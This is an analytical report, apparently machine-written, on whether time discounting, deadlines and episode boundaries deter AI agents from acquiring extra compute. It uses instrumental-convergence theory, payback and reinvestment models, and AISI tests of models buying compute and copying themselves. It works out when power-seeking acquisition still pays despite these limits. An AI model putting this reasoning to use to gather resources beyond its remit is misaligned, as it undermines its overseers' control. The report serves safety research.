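# Time discounting, deadlines and episode boundaries as limits on compute acquisition

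## Why computation is useful, and three ways to shorten an agent's horizon

Compute is the computing capacity an agent can use: processors, rented cloud time, or calls to other models. More of it helps with nearly any task, so researchers who worry about capable AI agents have long expected such agents to seek it, whatever goals they are given. Making an agent short-sighted looks like a natural remedy, because an agent that places no value on next year would seem to have no use for a data centre that opens then.

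Suppose an agent has eight hours to find the cheapest delivery routes for a large fleet of lorries. Its score depends only on the best plan it has when the eight hours end. It starts with one processor and an account for renting more. Does the eight-hour limit remove its reason to rent them?

Set-ups like this are common. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, gives agents five hours per task. If a task needs graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI work), the agent also gets a budget of GPU-hours for its own experiments. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the people who supplied comparison scores for one group of tasks similarly had eight hours and were told to do as well as they could.

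### What an agent gets from more compute

One published run resembles the lorry example. SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for launching jobs on cloud machines, gave the coding agent Claude Code sixteen GPUs for about eight hours. The agent's task was to improve a small language model's training script by trial and error, using five-minute experiments. One GPU can run about ten of these an hour, and the sixteen ran about ninety. The company estimates that the agent reached its best result in 8 hours, and that an agent with one GPU would have needed about 72. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the 72 hours come from a simulation and the company was promoting its own tool. But the extra GPUs almost certainly sped up the search, and with one GPU the agent would not have reached that result before an eight-hour deadline.

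Parallel attempts also changed how the agent searched. In a single five-minute wave, it tried six model widths and saw that wider was better. SkyPilot suggests that an agent testing one value at a time might have tried a single width, seen no gain and moved on. More compute can also improve plans, which are the only output in the lorry example, because a planner with more processors can compare more courses of action before choosing one.

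These gains run out. The first 200 or so experiments in the run lowered the model's error measure from 1.003 to 0.981, while the last 200 lowered it by less than 0.0001 each. Agents also waste the compute they already have. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) measured how AI research agents use GPU time, using a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs. Only 52% of the time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unneeded work, and the GPUs sat idle for the remaining 26%. Telling the agents to finish faster or to keep every GPU busy did not fix this. An agent that wastes half its GPU time may gain more from using that time well than from renting more.

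The SkyPilot run is evidence that compute is useful to an agent with eight hours to work, but not that such an agent will seek compute on its own. The company supplied the GPUs and asked the agent to use no more than sixteen, and the agent complied. Without prompting, the agent did notice that three of its chips were faster than the others, and it moved its confirmation runs onto them.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

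The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early case that agents will seek more computing power. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, so it forms the subgoal of getting more, and breaking into other people's computers is one way to do that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

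Omohundro gave more than one reason for the drives, and a time limit affects each reason differently. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that a system which improves its own algorithms will have "better performance forever". This reason is weaker for the lorry agent, which has only eight hours. But he also wrote, in the 2013 piece, that agents will prefer to acquire resources sooner because they can then use them for longer, and that reason still applies within eight hours.

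*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the argument mathematically. The universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources placed in a region determine which actions are available there, and actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is a sum over regions, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), and the agent picks the feasible strategy whose final state has the highest utility.

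An agent can have reason to exploit a region even if its utility is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in a region that may require resources but never uses them up, and that yields new ones along the way. Their example is solar panels that return the energy used to make them. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach without drawing on the region. If a cheap lunch there can supply what the agent needs for some strategy scoring above *u*, without taking resources that strategy needs elsewhere, then every optimal strategy exploits the region. A further theorem extends the result to an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

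This clean result gives only limited support for claims about compute under a deadline. In the model, a history's value depends only on its final state, so delay doesn't reduce it, and the agent has no deadline. In the worked example, the agent burns bits of information for energy and uses the energy to set other bits to 1. The proof that it burns nearly everything relies partly on adding steps to any strategy that leaves fuel unburnt, which a deadline would prevent. The general theorem, however, requires new resources to arrive in time for the actions that need them, so it should also apply to an agent with a deadline if there is enough time to both gather and use the resources.

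The agent in the model finds the best strategy without effort, so it has no thinking for more compute to speed up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this. They could represent computing power by letting the agent act only every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, but they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc" and suggest that the incentive to acquire computing power may apply only to bounded agents, which cannot work everything out. Every real agent is bounded, so this doesn't count against the thesis, but the case for compute in particular rests on informal argument and on examples like the GPU run.

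Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes Bostrom's formulation of the thesis for conflating two claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents would pursue them. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. He adds that even if agents tend to pursue power, we still don't know how much of it they would pursue. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He counts resources and cognitive enhancement as forms of power and finds "an element of truth" in the thesis, but he proves that in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

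Thorstad's distinction helps show how time limits differ from other safeguards. Teaching an agent not to steal processors gives it a reason to refrain but leaves the processors just as useful to it. A short horizon is supposed to make the extra processors useless to the agent's goal. If that works, nobody has to rely on the agent's restraint. If the processors are still useful within the horizon, the limit leaves the incentive intact, and whether the agent acts on it depends on its other values.

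### Reward, return and episode

Most discussion of short horizons borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward from some point onwards, and training searches for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. In its usual form the return is

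G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much weight a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, and a reward fifty steps away keeps about half of one per cent. At γ = 0 only r₀ remains, and the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such an agent completely "myopic". The same overview offers a second reading of the formula, in which 1 − γ is the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. When delay runs in clock time, the corresponding quantity is a discount rate δ, and a reward after time t has weight e^(−δt).

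An episode is a stretch of behaviour that the training process rewards as a unit, such as one game, one conversation or one attempt at the lorry problem. When it ends, the environment resets and a new episode begins. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the standard assumption that one episode does not affect the environment dynamics of the next. The rules of a board game guarantee this, but if an agent can save files or leave rented machines running, someone has to make sure the assumption holds.

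### Discounting, deadlines and episode boundaries

The three limits shorten a horizon in different ways. Discounting gives later results less and less weight, but never zero. If the lorry agent discounts with γ = 0.99 per minute, a saving after eight hours has about 0.8% of the weight of an immediate one, and a saving after nine hours has about 0.4%. A large enough saving at hour nine could still affect the agent's choices.

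A deadline has no such tail. If the deadline is eight hours away, an improvement at seven hours and fifty-nine minutes counts in full, and one two minutes later counts for nothing. Before that point, the deadline doesn't make the agent prefer earlier rewards to later ones. An agent that only needs a good plan at the end can spend the first three hours gathering equipment without losing anything, provided that the remaining five are productive enough. An agent that discounts steeply and could earn rewards throughout would give up valuable early rewards by doing the same.

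An episode boundary is part of the training process. Developers reward only what happens before the boundary, but this does not determine what the trained agent will care about. The same is true of a discount factor that appears only in the training formula. An agent trained on eight-hour episodes might come to value only results within eight hours, or it might come to value cheap deliveries no matter when they happen. Developers can also combine the limits, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that practitioners often use a discount factor even when episodes are finite.

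### Concern and foresight

A "short-sighted" agent may not care about the distant future, or it may be unable to predict that far ahead. An agent can have either trait without the other, and only the lack of concern affects what it has reason to want. "Horizon" on its own will mean the horizon of concern, which is how far into the future the agent's goal counts consequences.

Many working systems plan over a shorter horizon than their goals cover. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) looks six steps ahead, acts, observes what happened and plans again. Looking further ahead does not reliably improve results, because errors in the predicted future compound. Extending the planning range to twenty steps worsened results on three of four tasks, by between 8.8% and 85.8%, and more than tripled the computation needed for planning. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*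 (2018) describes a related practice, in which an agent plans with a smaller discount factor than the one its designers use to judge it. The best discount factor for planning rises as the agent's model of the world becomes more accurate. So this kind of short-sightedness, which affects the agent's planning but not its goal, tends to fade as the agent improves.

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can still prepare for the long run. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a short-horizon planner with a learned estimate of the long-term value of the resulting state, to keep its plans from being myopic. If such an estimate assigns higher value to states with more processors, the agent can acquire processors by looking a few steps ahead, without working out what it would use them for.

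An agent can also predict the distant future well while caring only about the near term. The lorry agent might forecast freight demand ten years out with great accuracy and give the forecast no weight, because its goal covers only the first eight hours.

### The hopeful argument

The argument for relying on a short horizon is that acquiring compute is an investment, in which the agent gives up time, money or output now for more output later. An agent with a short enough horizon does not value the later output, so it has no reason to invest.

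At γ = 0, the argument succeeds completely for any acquisition that earns no reward in itself, because all the benefits come at least one step later and have no weight. Much milder limits still rule out the largest projects. A chip factory takes years to build, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon gains nothing from starting one. Another advantage of the argument is that it doesn't require the agent to share human values or respect property, only to be indifferent to what comes after the horizon.

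The argument depends on how soon "later" is. For the lorry agent, it may mean twenty minutes from now. If the agent can rent a hundred processors in five minutes, it has most of its eight hours left to use them, so the argument gives it no reason not to rent. The comparison that matters is between the time new compute takes to return more than it cost and the time the agent has left. It also matters whether the limit is on time or on steps, because computing faster lets an agent do more work in eight hours but doesn't give it more steps.

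An agent that thinks its deadline might be extended has some reason to prepare for the extension, even if its developers do not intend to grant one. The argument also assumes that the agent's own goal stops at the horizon. Developers choose the episodes and rewards, but they do not specify that goal directly. Whether training on short episodes produces an agent with a short horizon is an empirical question.

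## When extra computation pays for itself before a deadline

The lorry agent has eight hours to find a good plan, and it could rent more processors before it starts. Renting is worthwhile if the extra processors save more time than it takes to get them. The formulas and worked figures below were calculated for this report unless a source is credited.

### A single purchase

Suppose an agent produces one unit of output per hour and wants as much output as possible by a deadline *T*. Getting more compute stops its work for a time *d*, after which it works *s* times as fast. Without the purchase it produces T units, and with the purchase it produces s(T − d). The purchase therefore pays if

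s(T − d) > T, or equivalently T > ds/(s − 1).

Suppose an agent that produces one unit of work an hour stops for an hour to acquire compute (*d* = 1), then works 10 times as fast (*s* = 10). Without discounting, it produces more by the deadline if it has more than about 67 minutes in total. With eight hours, it would produce 70 units instead of 8.

Once the speed-up is large, the delay *d* matters much more than the exact value of *s*, because any speed-up of at least a doubling breaks even between *d* and 2*d*. If the lorry agent can rent processors in five minutes, a doubling breaks even within ten minutes and a 10% improvement within 55. A 1% improvement would need 505 minutes, slightly more than the eight hours available. The deadline here therefore removes the incentive only for improvements of about 1% or less, which hardly matter.

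The condition implies that the longest delay the agent should accept is T(1 − 1/s). With eight hours available, that is 4 hours for a twofold speed-up and 7.2 hours for a tenfold one. The sixteen GPUs in the SkyPilot run completed about nine times as many experiments per hour as one GPU would have. Judged by the number of experiments alone, an agent with one GPU and eight hours would gain from adding the other fifteen even if adding them took seven hours.

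Many agents would not have to stop working to acquire more compute. Suppose an agent has time T before its deadline and orders machines that will arrive after a delay d and multiply its speed by s. If the machines arrive before the deadline and the agent keeps working at its old speed while it waits, it produces d + s(T − d), which is more than the T it would produce without them. When the extra compute is a call to another model, the wait may be only a few seconds. A deadline short enough to remove the incentive to make that call would leave almost no time for the task.

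If each extra hour of computing improves the plan by less than the hour before, acquiring more compute still becomes worthwhile at the same point as it would without diminishing returns, but the gain is smaller. A smaller gain matters when acquiring compute has another drawback, such as spending money or breaking a rule the agent would prefer to keep, because that drawback can more easily outweigh it.

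### A task of fixed size

An agent with a fixed job gains nothing from producing more than the job requires. Suppose the job takes 20 hours at the agent's present speed, and buying more compute again takes one hour and makes the agent ten times as fast. The agent then finishes in 3 hours, one to buy the compute and two to work.

If the deadline is 24 hours away, the agent can finish without buying extra compute. If it is 8 hours away, the agent must buy extra compute to finish. If it is 2 hours away, the agent fails either way. Tightening the deadline from 24 hours to 8 therefore creates an incentive to buy compute, and only a much tighter deadline removes it.

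In general, a job of *W* hours takes d + W/s hours with the purchase. If the deadline falls between that figure and *W*, the agent succeeds only if it buys. In the example, this covers deadlines between 3 and 20 hours. This makes the deadline hard to use as a safeguard, because any deadline tight enough to make the purchase pointless also makes the job impossible. The agent can finish without buying only if the deadline allows at least *W* hours.

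Even the two-hour limit is weaker if the agent gets credit for each part of the job it completes. It can spend the first hour buying computation and then do ten hours' worth of work in the second, which completes half the job. Without the purchase, it would complete only a tenth.

A generous deadline discourages an agent from buying extra compute only if the agent doesn't value finishing early. It might value finishing early if, for example, it can start another rewarded job as soon as this one is done. It will then buy whenever buying brings the finish forward, which happens if W > ds/(s − 1). This is the payback condition with the length of the job, W, in place of the deadline. The job takes 20 hours, far more than the 67 minutes required, and a later deadline would not weaken the incentive to buy.

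An agent may also buy computation to be more certain of meeting the deadline. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the job takes 30 hours instead of the estimated 20. At its present speed, the agent has a 90% chance of meeting the 24-hour deadline. With the purchase, even the 30-hour job would take only 4 hours, so the agent is almost certain to finish on time if the purchase itself is reliable. The agent will therefore buy if it wants the highest possible chance of success, but it need not if it accepts 90%.

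Some evidence suggests that agents succeed more often with more compute. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent's capability as a curve that depends on how much compute the agent may use while it works, rather than as a single score. According to The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI tested models on seven benchmarks with varying budgets, and success rates rose by up to 25% as the budgets grew. Newer models gained disproportionately. Unlike a faster machine, a larger budget spent on longer thinking uses up more of the agent's time. An agent with a few hours to spare can still think for longer, and one that runs attempts in parallel may not need the extra hours.

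One old proposal is to build agents that "satisfice", or carry out any plan that passes a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who credit the idea to Herbert Simon, are not sure it would be safe, because building a powerful helper agent is also a way to pass the threshold. The same worry applies to renting processors. A satisficing agent with 24 hours doesn't need them, but a plan that includes renting them also passes the threshold, which gives the agent no reason to reject it.

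### Reinvesting output

Some agents could buy compute repeatedly. An agent that sells its work, for example, could spend the proceeds on more processors, sell more work and buy again. At each moment it has to choose whether to use its capacity for production or for growth.

Suppose an agent's capacity grows at a rate *g* when it reinvests everything. If capacity doubles every ten days, *g* is about 0.069 per day. An agent that produces today gets one day's output. If it invests today instead, it gets about 7% more capacity for every remaining day. That extra capacity yields about two days' output if 30 days are left, so investing is better, but only about 0.7 of a day's output if 10 days are left, so producing is better. The two choices yield the same output when the time left is 1/*g*, which here is 14.4 days. The best plan is to invest everything until that point and only produce from then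 on.

Starting from one unit of capacity, an agent that follows this plan produces e^(g*T* − 1)/g by the deadline, if *T* is longer than 1/g. An agent that never invests produces *T*. The results for a ten-day doubling time are as follows.

| Deadline | Days spent investing | Capacity at the switch, relative to the start | Output, relative to never investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 1 | 1 |
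| 30 days | 15.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 45.6 | 23.5 | 5.7 |
| 90 days | 75.6 | 188 | 30 |

A two-week deadline completely removes the incentive to reinvest, and a one-month deadline leaves only a modest gain. For an agent with eight hours, reinvestment is worthwhile only if capacity can double in less than about five and a half hours, which would be very fast for a business that has to find customers. If capacity doubled every hour, the eight-hour agent would invest for the first six and a half hours and produce 17 times as much as it would without reinvesting.

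The switching rule is a known result in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing actions over time. *Elements of Optimal Control Theory*, a set of teaching notes, derives it for insects such as wasps, whose colonies last one season. At the end of summer the whole colony dies except for the young queens, so the colony does best by having as many reproductives (queens and males) as possible on the last day. Until then, it can put a fraction *u* of its effort into raising workers, which gather the food, and the rest into raising reproductives:

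w′ = buw − μw, q′ = c(1 − u)w

Here *w* is the number of workers and *q* is the number of reproductives. The constants *b* and *c* measure how quickly the workers' effort produces new workers and new reproductives, respectively, and μ is the workers' death rate.

The proof works backwards from the end of the season. It assigns to each moment a value for one extra worker, measured in final reproductives. On the last day that value is zero, because a worker that appears then has no time to raise anything. Further back it is higher, since the worker has longer to contribute. The colony should raise only workers for as long as *b* times this value exceeds *c*, and only reproductives after that. The switch comes at

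t = T + (1/μ) ln(1 − μ/b).

If no workers die, this becomes T − 1/b, the same rule as before with *b* in the role of *g*.

The constant *c* has dropped out, so a more productive use for the finished capacity doesn't change the date on which an agent buying compute should stop investing, as long as the growth rate stays the same. Losing capacity makes that date earlier. If the agent loses 2% of its capacity each day, perhaps because leases lapse, and its capacity would otherwise double every ten days, it should stop investing 17 days before the deadline instead of 14.4.

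*Elements of Optimal Control Theory* adds that real colonies follow this policy closely. However, *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) reports that in several species a colony raises workers and reproductives side by side for a while. Biologists have usually explained this as a hedge against seasons of unpredictable length. The 2007 paper tested that explanation with a model in which season length varies, and found little support for it. In the model, the best switching date moves earlier as the variation grows, but an abrupt switch remains the best strategy until the variation becomes extreme. For one bee species near Würzburg in Germany, the researchers estimated a variation of about 5 days in a 50-day season, which is too little to justify a gradual change.

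An AI agent unsure of its deadline might not be as cautious as the colonies in that model. There, a strategy's success is the geometric mean of its results over many years, so one disastrous year does lasting damage. An agent that maximises its average output would ignore moderate uncertainty and invest until 1/g before the expected deadline, provided that this point comes before the earliest possible deadline.

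The larger figures in the table are probably too high for any real agent. To get 30 times the output in 90 days, the agent has to hold 188 times its original capacity by day 76. It would have to keep finding buyers for its work and processors to rent, without its own demand raising the rental price. The model also has output growing in proportion to capacity, which often doesn't happen in practice.

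### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps in a task have to wait for earlier steps to finish, and extra processors do not shorten the wait. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) made this point against machines built from many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in typical programs were for "data management housekeeping", which seemed to be inherently sequential. He thought that even with some improvement, this overhead alone would limit a machine to five to seven times the sequential rate.

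His paper contains no equations, but his name is now attached to a formula. If a fraction *f* of the work is serial, so that its steps must happen one after another, then *N* processors finish the whole job faster by a factor of

s = 1/(f + (1 − f)/N).

If half the work is serial, ten processors make the job 1.8 times as fast, a hundred make it 1.98 times as fast, and no number can make it more than twice as fast.

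Putting this formula into the payback condition gives

T > d / [(1 − f)(1 − 1/N)].

If half the work is serial and acquiring processors takes time d, ten processors make up for the delay after 2.2d and a hundred after 2.02d. If renting takes five minutes, either purchase makes up the lost time within about eleven minutes. An agent with hours to work therefore still has reason to buy some compute, but serial steps weaken its reason to buy a lot.

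The effect on a job of fixed size is stronger. If half of the 20-hour job is serial, those ten hours remain however many processors the agent has, and buying takes another hour, so the agent needs at least 11 hours. The purchase that was essential for meeting the 8-hour deadline therefore no longer helps. Buying now determines whether the agent finishes on time only for deadlines of 11–20 hours, rather than 3–20. Even with 188 times its original capacity, an agent would finish a half-serial job less than twice as fast.

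Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that when people get a more powerful computer, they usually run a bigger or more detailed problem in about the same time. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on 1,024 processors, enlarging each problem to suit the machine, and achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. For a problem of fixed size, a serial share of 1% would have limited the speed-up to 91. By Gustafson's measure, if serial steps take up a fraction *f* of the running time on a machine with *N* processors, that machine does *f* + (1 − *f*)*N* times as much work as a single processor could in the same time.

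The lorry agent resembles Gustafson's users, since its time is fixed and its search is open-ended. Suppose reading the data and writing up the plan take four hours on any machine. With a hundred processors, the agent can examine up to a hundred times as many routes in the other four hours. The plan won't be a hundred times better, because later routes improve it less and less. But the limit of 2 doesn't apply here, because the agent wants to do more in the same time rather than finish a set job sooner.

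The limit returns if the number of serial steps grows with the amount of work. An agent that must study each batch of results before choosing the next spends more time studying as it runs more batches. Larger batches, like those in the SkyPilot run, reduce the problem but do not help when each experiment depends on the one before.

### Price and delay in 2026

So far this section has counted only the time that buying takes, but rented processors also cost money. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted prices for 17 GPU models at 75 providers. The median hourly price of a newest-generation GPU without a long contract rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell. Some of these changes may reflect which chips were listed, since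 the mix varies from month to month.

Prices for a single chip also vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. Amazon's cloud service charges $47.757 an hour for a block of eight, paid in advance. At the listed hourly rates, eight H100s for the lorry agent's eight hours would cost between $95 and $447. A small improvement in the routes could easily be worth more than that to a company with a large fleet.

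The rental price reduces the effective speed-up in the payback condition. If the rental fee is *p* dollars per hour and the agent's output at its original speed is worth *v* dollars per hour, *s* becomes *s* − *p*/*v*. With a tenfold speed-up, a one-hour delay and the Amazon price, the minimum deadline rises from 67 minutes to 69 if the agent's output is worth $20 an hour. If the output is worth less than about $5.30 an hour, the rental loses money however long the deadline is. So for an agent with hours to work, price mostly determines whether renting is worthwhile and has little effect on how much time the agent needs.

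This calculation applies only if spending money counts against the agent's goal. Developers often give an agent a fixed budget, as *FrontierCS 2* does with GPU-hours. If the agent gets no credit for what it leaves unspent, each hour of rental is effectively free until the budget runs out. A spending cap then limits how much compute the agent can get through that account, but it doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to get more.

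The delay is harder to estimate than the price. Five minutes is plausible for renting one machine if the provider has stock and the agent already has an account and a means of payment. Large orders can be much harder to fill. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from a research firm that helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, compares renting a whole cluster to trying to buy drugs. During such a shortage, an agent with eight hours might get a few processors almost at once and have no chance of getting a thousand. The deadline then limits large purchases, but how much it limits them depends on the rental market, which the agent's developers do not control.

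### Whether agents can obtain compute

An agent also has to be able to complete the purchase. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results from RepliBench, the institute's tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other machines. Some of these tests involve buying compute from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

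The 60% covers four kinds of task, so it doesn't measure success at buying compute alone: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute and keeping it running there. The best models did better at obtaining compute and money than at the later steps. Obtaining compute and money is the relevant part for the lorry agent, which needs more processors for a few hours and doesn't need to copy itself. But the tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't guarantee success outside. The results are about a year old, so they may understate what current models can do.

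A low success rate would not by itself remove the incentive. Suppose the agent makes one attempt, which takes an hour and either gives it a tenfold speed-up or achieves nothing. With a 60% chance of success, an agent that maximises its expected output gains from trying if its deadline is more than 71 minutes away. With a 5% chance, it gains if the deadline is more than about three and a quarter hours away, so an agent with eight hours should still try. These percentages are illustrative, not measured. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt only loses time. If failure would lead the developers to stop the run, the agent would need much better odds.

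A model may have the skill and the incentive but not act on them. AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves without being prompted during the period its report covers.

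## How steep discounting must be to remove the incentive

How steep discounting must be to deter an agent from buying compute depends mostly on how quickly the purchase repays its cost. As before, formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations.

### A single purchase

Take the agent that produces one unit of output an hour and can stop work for a time *d* to become *s* times as fast. It now has no deadline, but a result after time *t* has weight e^(−δt). Without the purchase, its discounted output adds up to 1/δ. With the purchase, the total is s·e^(−δd)/δ. The agent therefore buys if

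s·e^(−δd) > 1, or equivalently δ < ln(s)/d.

So the agent declines an *s*-fold speed-up only if the wait cuts the weight of a result to less than 1/*s*. If a tenfold speed-up takes an hour to get, the delay must remove more than nine-tenths of a result's value, which means the value must halve in under about 18 minutes.

This halving time, or half-life, is easier to picture than δ. The table gives the half-life below which the agent no longer buys.

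| Speed-up | 5-minute delay | 1-hour delay | 1-day delay | 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day | 3 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 minutes | 18 minutes | 7.2 hours | 11 months |
| 100 times | 45 seconds | 9 minutes | 3.6 hours | 5 months |

A half-life of one month rules out everything in the last column, which roughly fits a chip factory, and nothing in the other three. Mild discounting is therefore enough to stop an agent from building its own hardware but not from renting it.

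For an agent to pass up a five-minute compute rental that gives a tenfold speed-up, its discounting must have a half-life of 90 seconds. Few developers would have a use for such an agent, because it would give a result one hour away about a trillionth of the weight of an immediate one. It would also refuse to spend five minutes reading its data, even if reading made its work ten times as good, because discounting applies to all preparation, not only to acquiring compute.

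Adding a deadline *T* changes the condition to s·e^(−δd) > 1 + (s − 1)e^(−δT). For the tenfold speed-up after an hour, a two-hour deadline raises the critical half-life from 18 minutes to 19. An eight-hour deadline makes practically no difference, since an agent that discounts this steeply already gives almost no weight to anything eight hours away.

### Purchases that discounting does not deter

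These thresholds exist only because the agent stops working while it acquires the compute. If it can order machines and keep working at its old speed until they arrive, it gives up no early output. Discounting then reduces the gain but never makes it a loss, so the agent buys at any discount rate. An hourly rental fee doesn't change this, because the agent pays for each hour as it gets the extra output. But a fee paid in advance can make the rental a loss. If the five-minute, tenfold rental costs as much as one hour of the agent's present output is worth, a half-life under about seven minutes deters the agent.

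The lorry agent is a harder case still, because its developers score the best plan it has after eight hours, so every plan has the same weight, e^(−8δ). Steeper discounting reduces the value of every score by the same proportion and doesn't change which course of action leads to the best one. Discounting would affect the decision only if the agent had to give up an earlier reward, for example if it could hand in a plan at any time and collect its score at once.

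For a job of fixed size, discounting can create the incentive to buy compute. The agent with a 20-hour job and a 24-hour deadline had no need to buy any, but if it discounts at all, it would rather finish after 3 hours than after 20. With a half-life of 17 hours, the earlier finish is worth twice as much, and steeper discounting increases this ratio. The condition for buying is W > ds/(s − 1), which is the same for any agent that values finishing early and does not depend on δ.

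### Reinvestment

The threshold is simpler for the agent that can reinvest its output and grow at a rate *g*. With no deadline, if it invests until time τ and then only produces, its discounted output is e^((g − δ)τ)/δ. When the discount rate δ is greater than *g*, this falls as τ rises, so the agent should never invest. Discounting therefore deters reinvestment only if results lose half their value in less time than capacity takes to double.

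Discounting works best against acquisition that compounds slowly. If capacity doubles every ten days, the discount half-life has to be under ten days to remove the incentive. That is much milder discounting than a half-life of 18 minutes, and the agent could still do a day's work.

When δ is less than *g*, an agent with no deadline has no best plan. Suppose the discounting half-life is 20 days. If the agent waits ten more days before using its capacity, the capacity doubles and its results lose about 29% of their weight, for a net gain of 41%. The same is true on every date, so the agent can improve any plan to start producing by starting later. But waiting forever is the worst plan, because the agent then produces nothing.

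This problem arises only for an agent that can grow without limit and values output linearly, so that the millionth unit is worth as much to it as the first. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. They prove that a best policy then exists if the weights add up to a finite total, as they do under ordinary discounting. An agent that values each extra unit of output less than the last also has a best plan. If its satisfaction at each moment rises with the logarithm of its output, it should use a fraction δ/*g* of its capacity for production and reinvest the rest. With a 20-day half-life and a ten-day doubling time, it should reinvest half its capacity. The threshold is still δ = *g*, where the agent reinvests nothing.

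A deadline also restores a best plan for the linear agent. It should stop investing at a time

(1/δ) ln(g/(g − δ))

before the end. Without discounting this becomes 1/*g*, the rule from the undiscounted model. The results for a ten-day doubling time are as follows.

| Half-life of results | Days before the deadline when investing stops |
|---|---|
| No discounting | 14.4 |
| 40 days | 16.6 |
| 20 days | 20 |
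| 12 days | 31 |
| 11 days | 38 |
| 10 days or less | The agent never invests |

Discounting has little effect until the half-life is close to the doubling time. With a 90-day deadline and a 20-day half-life, the agent still invests for 70 days and reaches 128 times its original capacity, compared with 188 times without discounting. A developer who underestimated how quickly an agent could double its capacity might therefore choose a discount rate that seemed safe but gave almost no protection.

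### What theorems about power imply for discounting

The models so far assume a known goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask instead what is useful for many possible goals, and their measure of usefulness includes the discount factor γ. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and each state has a reward. For a state *x*, they define

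POWER(x, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(x, γ) − R(x)].

Here V(x, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *x*, and R(x) is the reward for being in *x* now, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over many reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Their worked example compares three states, with the reward of each state drawn at random between 0 and 1:

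- From a dead end, the agent can go nowhere. Its POWER is 1/2 for every γ, the average of one random draw.
- From a state in a free pair, the agent can settle in whichever of two states is better. Its POWER is 2/3 for every γ, the average of the better of two draws.
- From a state in a restricted pair, the agent can stay put or visit a second state, but it must return from the second state at once. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

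The restricted pair is the only one whose POWER depends on γ. Near γ = 0, its POWER is 0.67, the same as the free pair's, because only the next step counts and both pairs offer two choices for it. Its POWER falls to 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 near γ = 1, because a far-sighted agent loses reward when it has to leave the better state every other step.

Very short-sighted agents do not have a strong reason to seek options, even though the dead end has lower POWER than either pair when γ is almost zero. POWER includes the factor (1 − γ)/γ, which rescales future reward to the same size whatever the discounting. Without this rescaling, POWER adds γ/(1 − γ) times its value to the reward the agent expects from a state. The gap of 1/6 between the free pair and the dead end then amounts to 1.5 units of reward at γ = 0.9, 0.17 at γ = 0.5 and less than 0.02 at γ = 0.1.

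The advantage disappears at exactly γ = 0. Turner and colleagues consider an agent at a fork, where the right branch leads to the free pair and the left branch to the restricted one. With γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the next state on each branch. If those rewards come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be larger, so neither branch is favoured.

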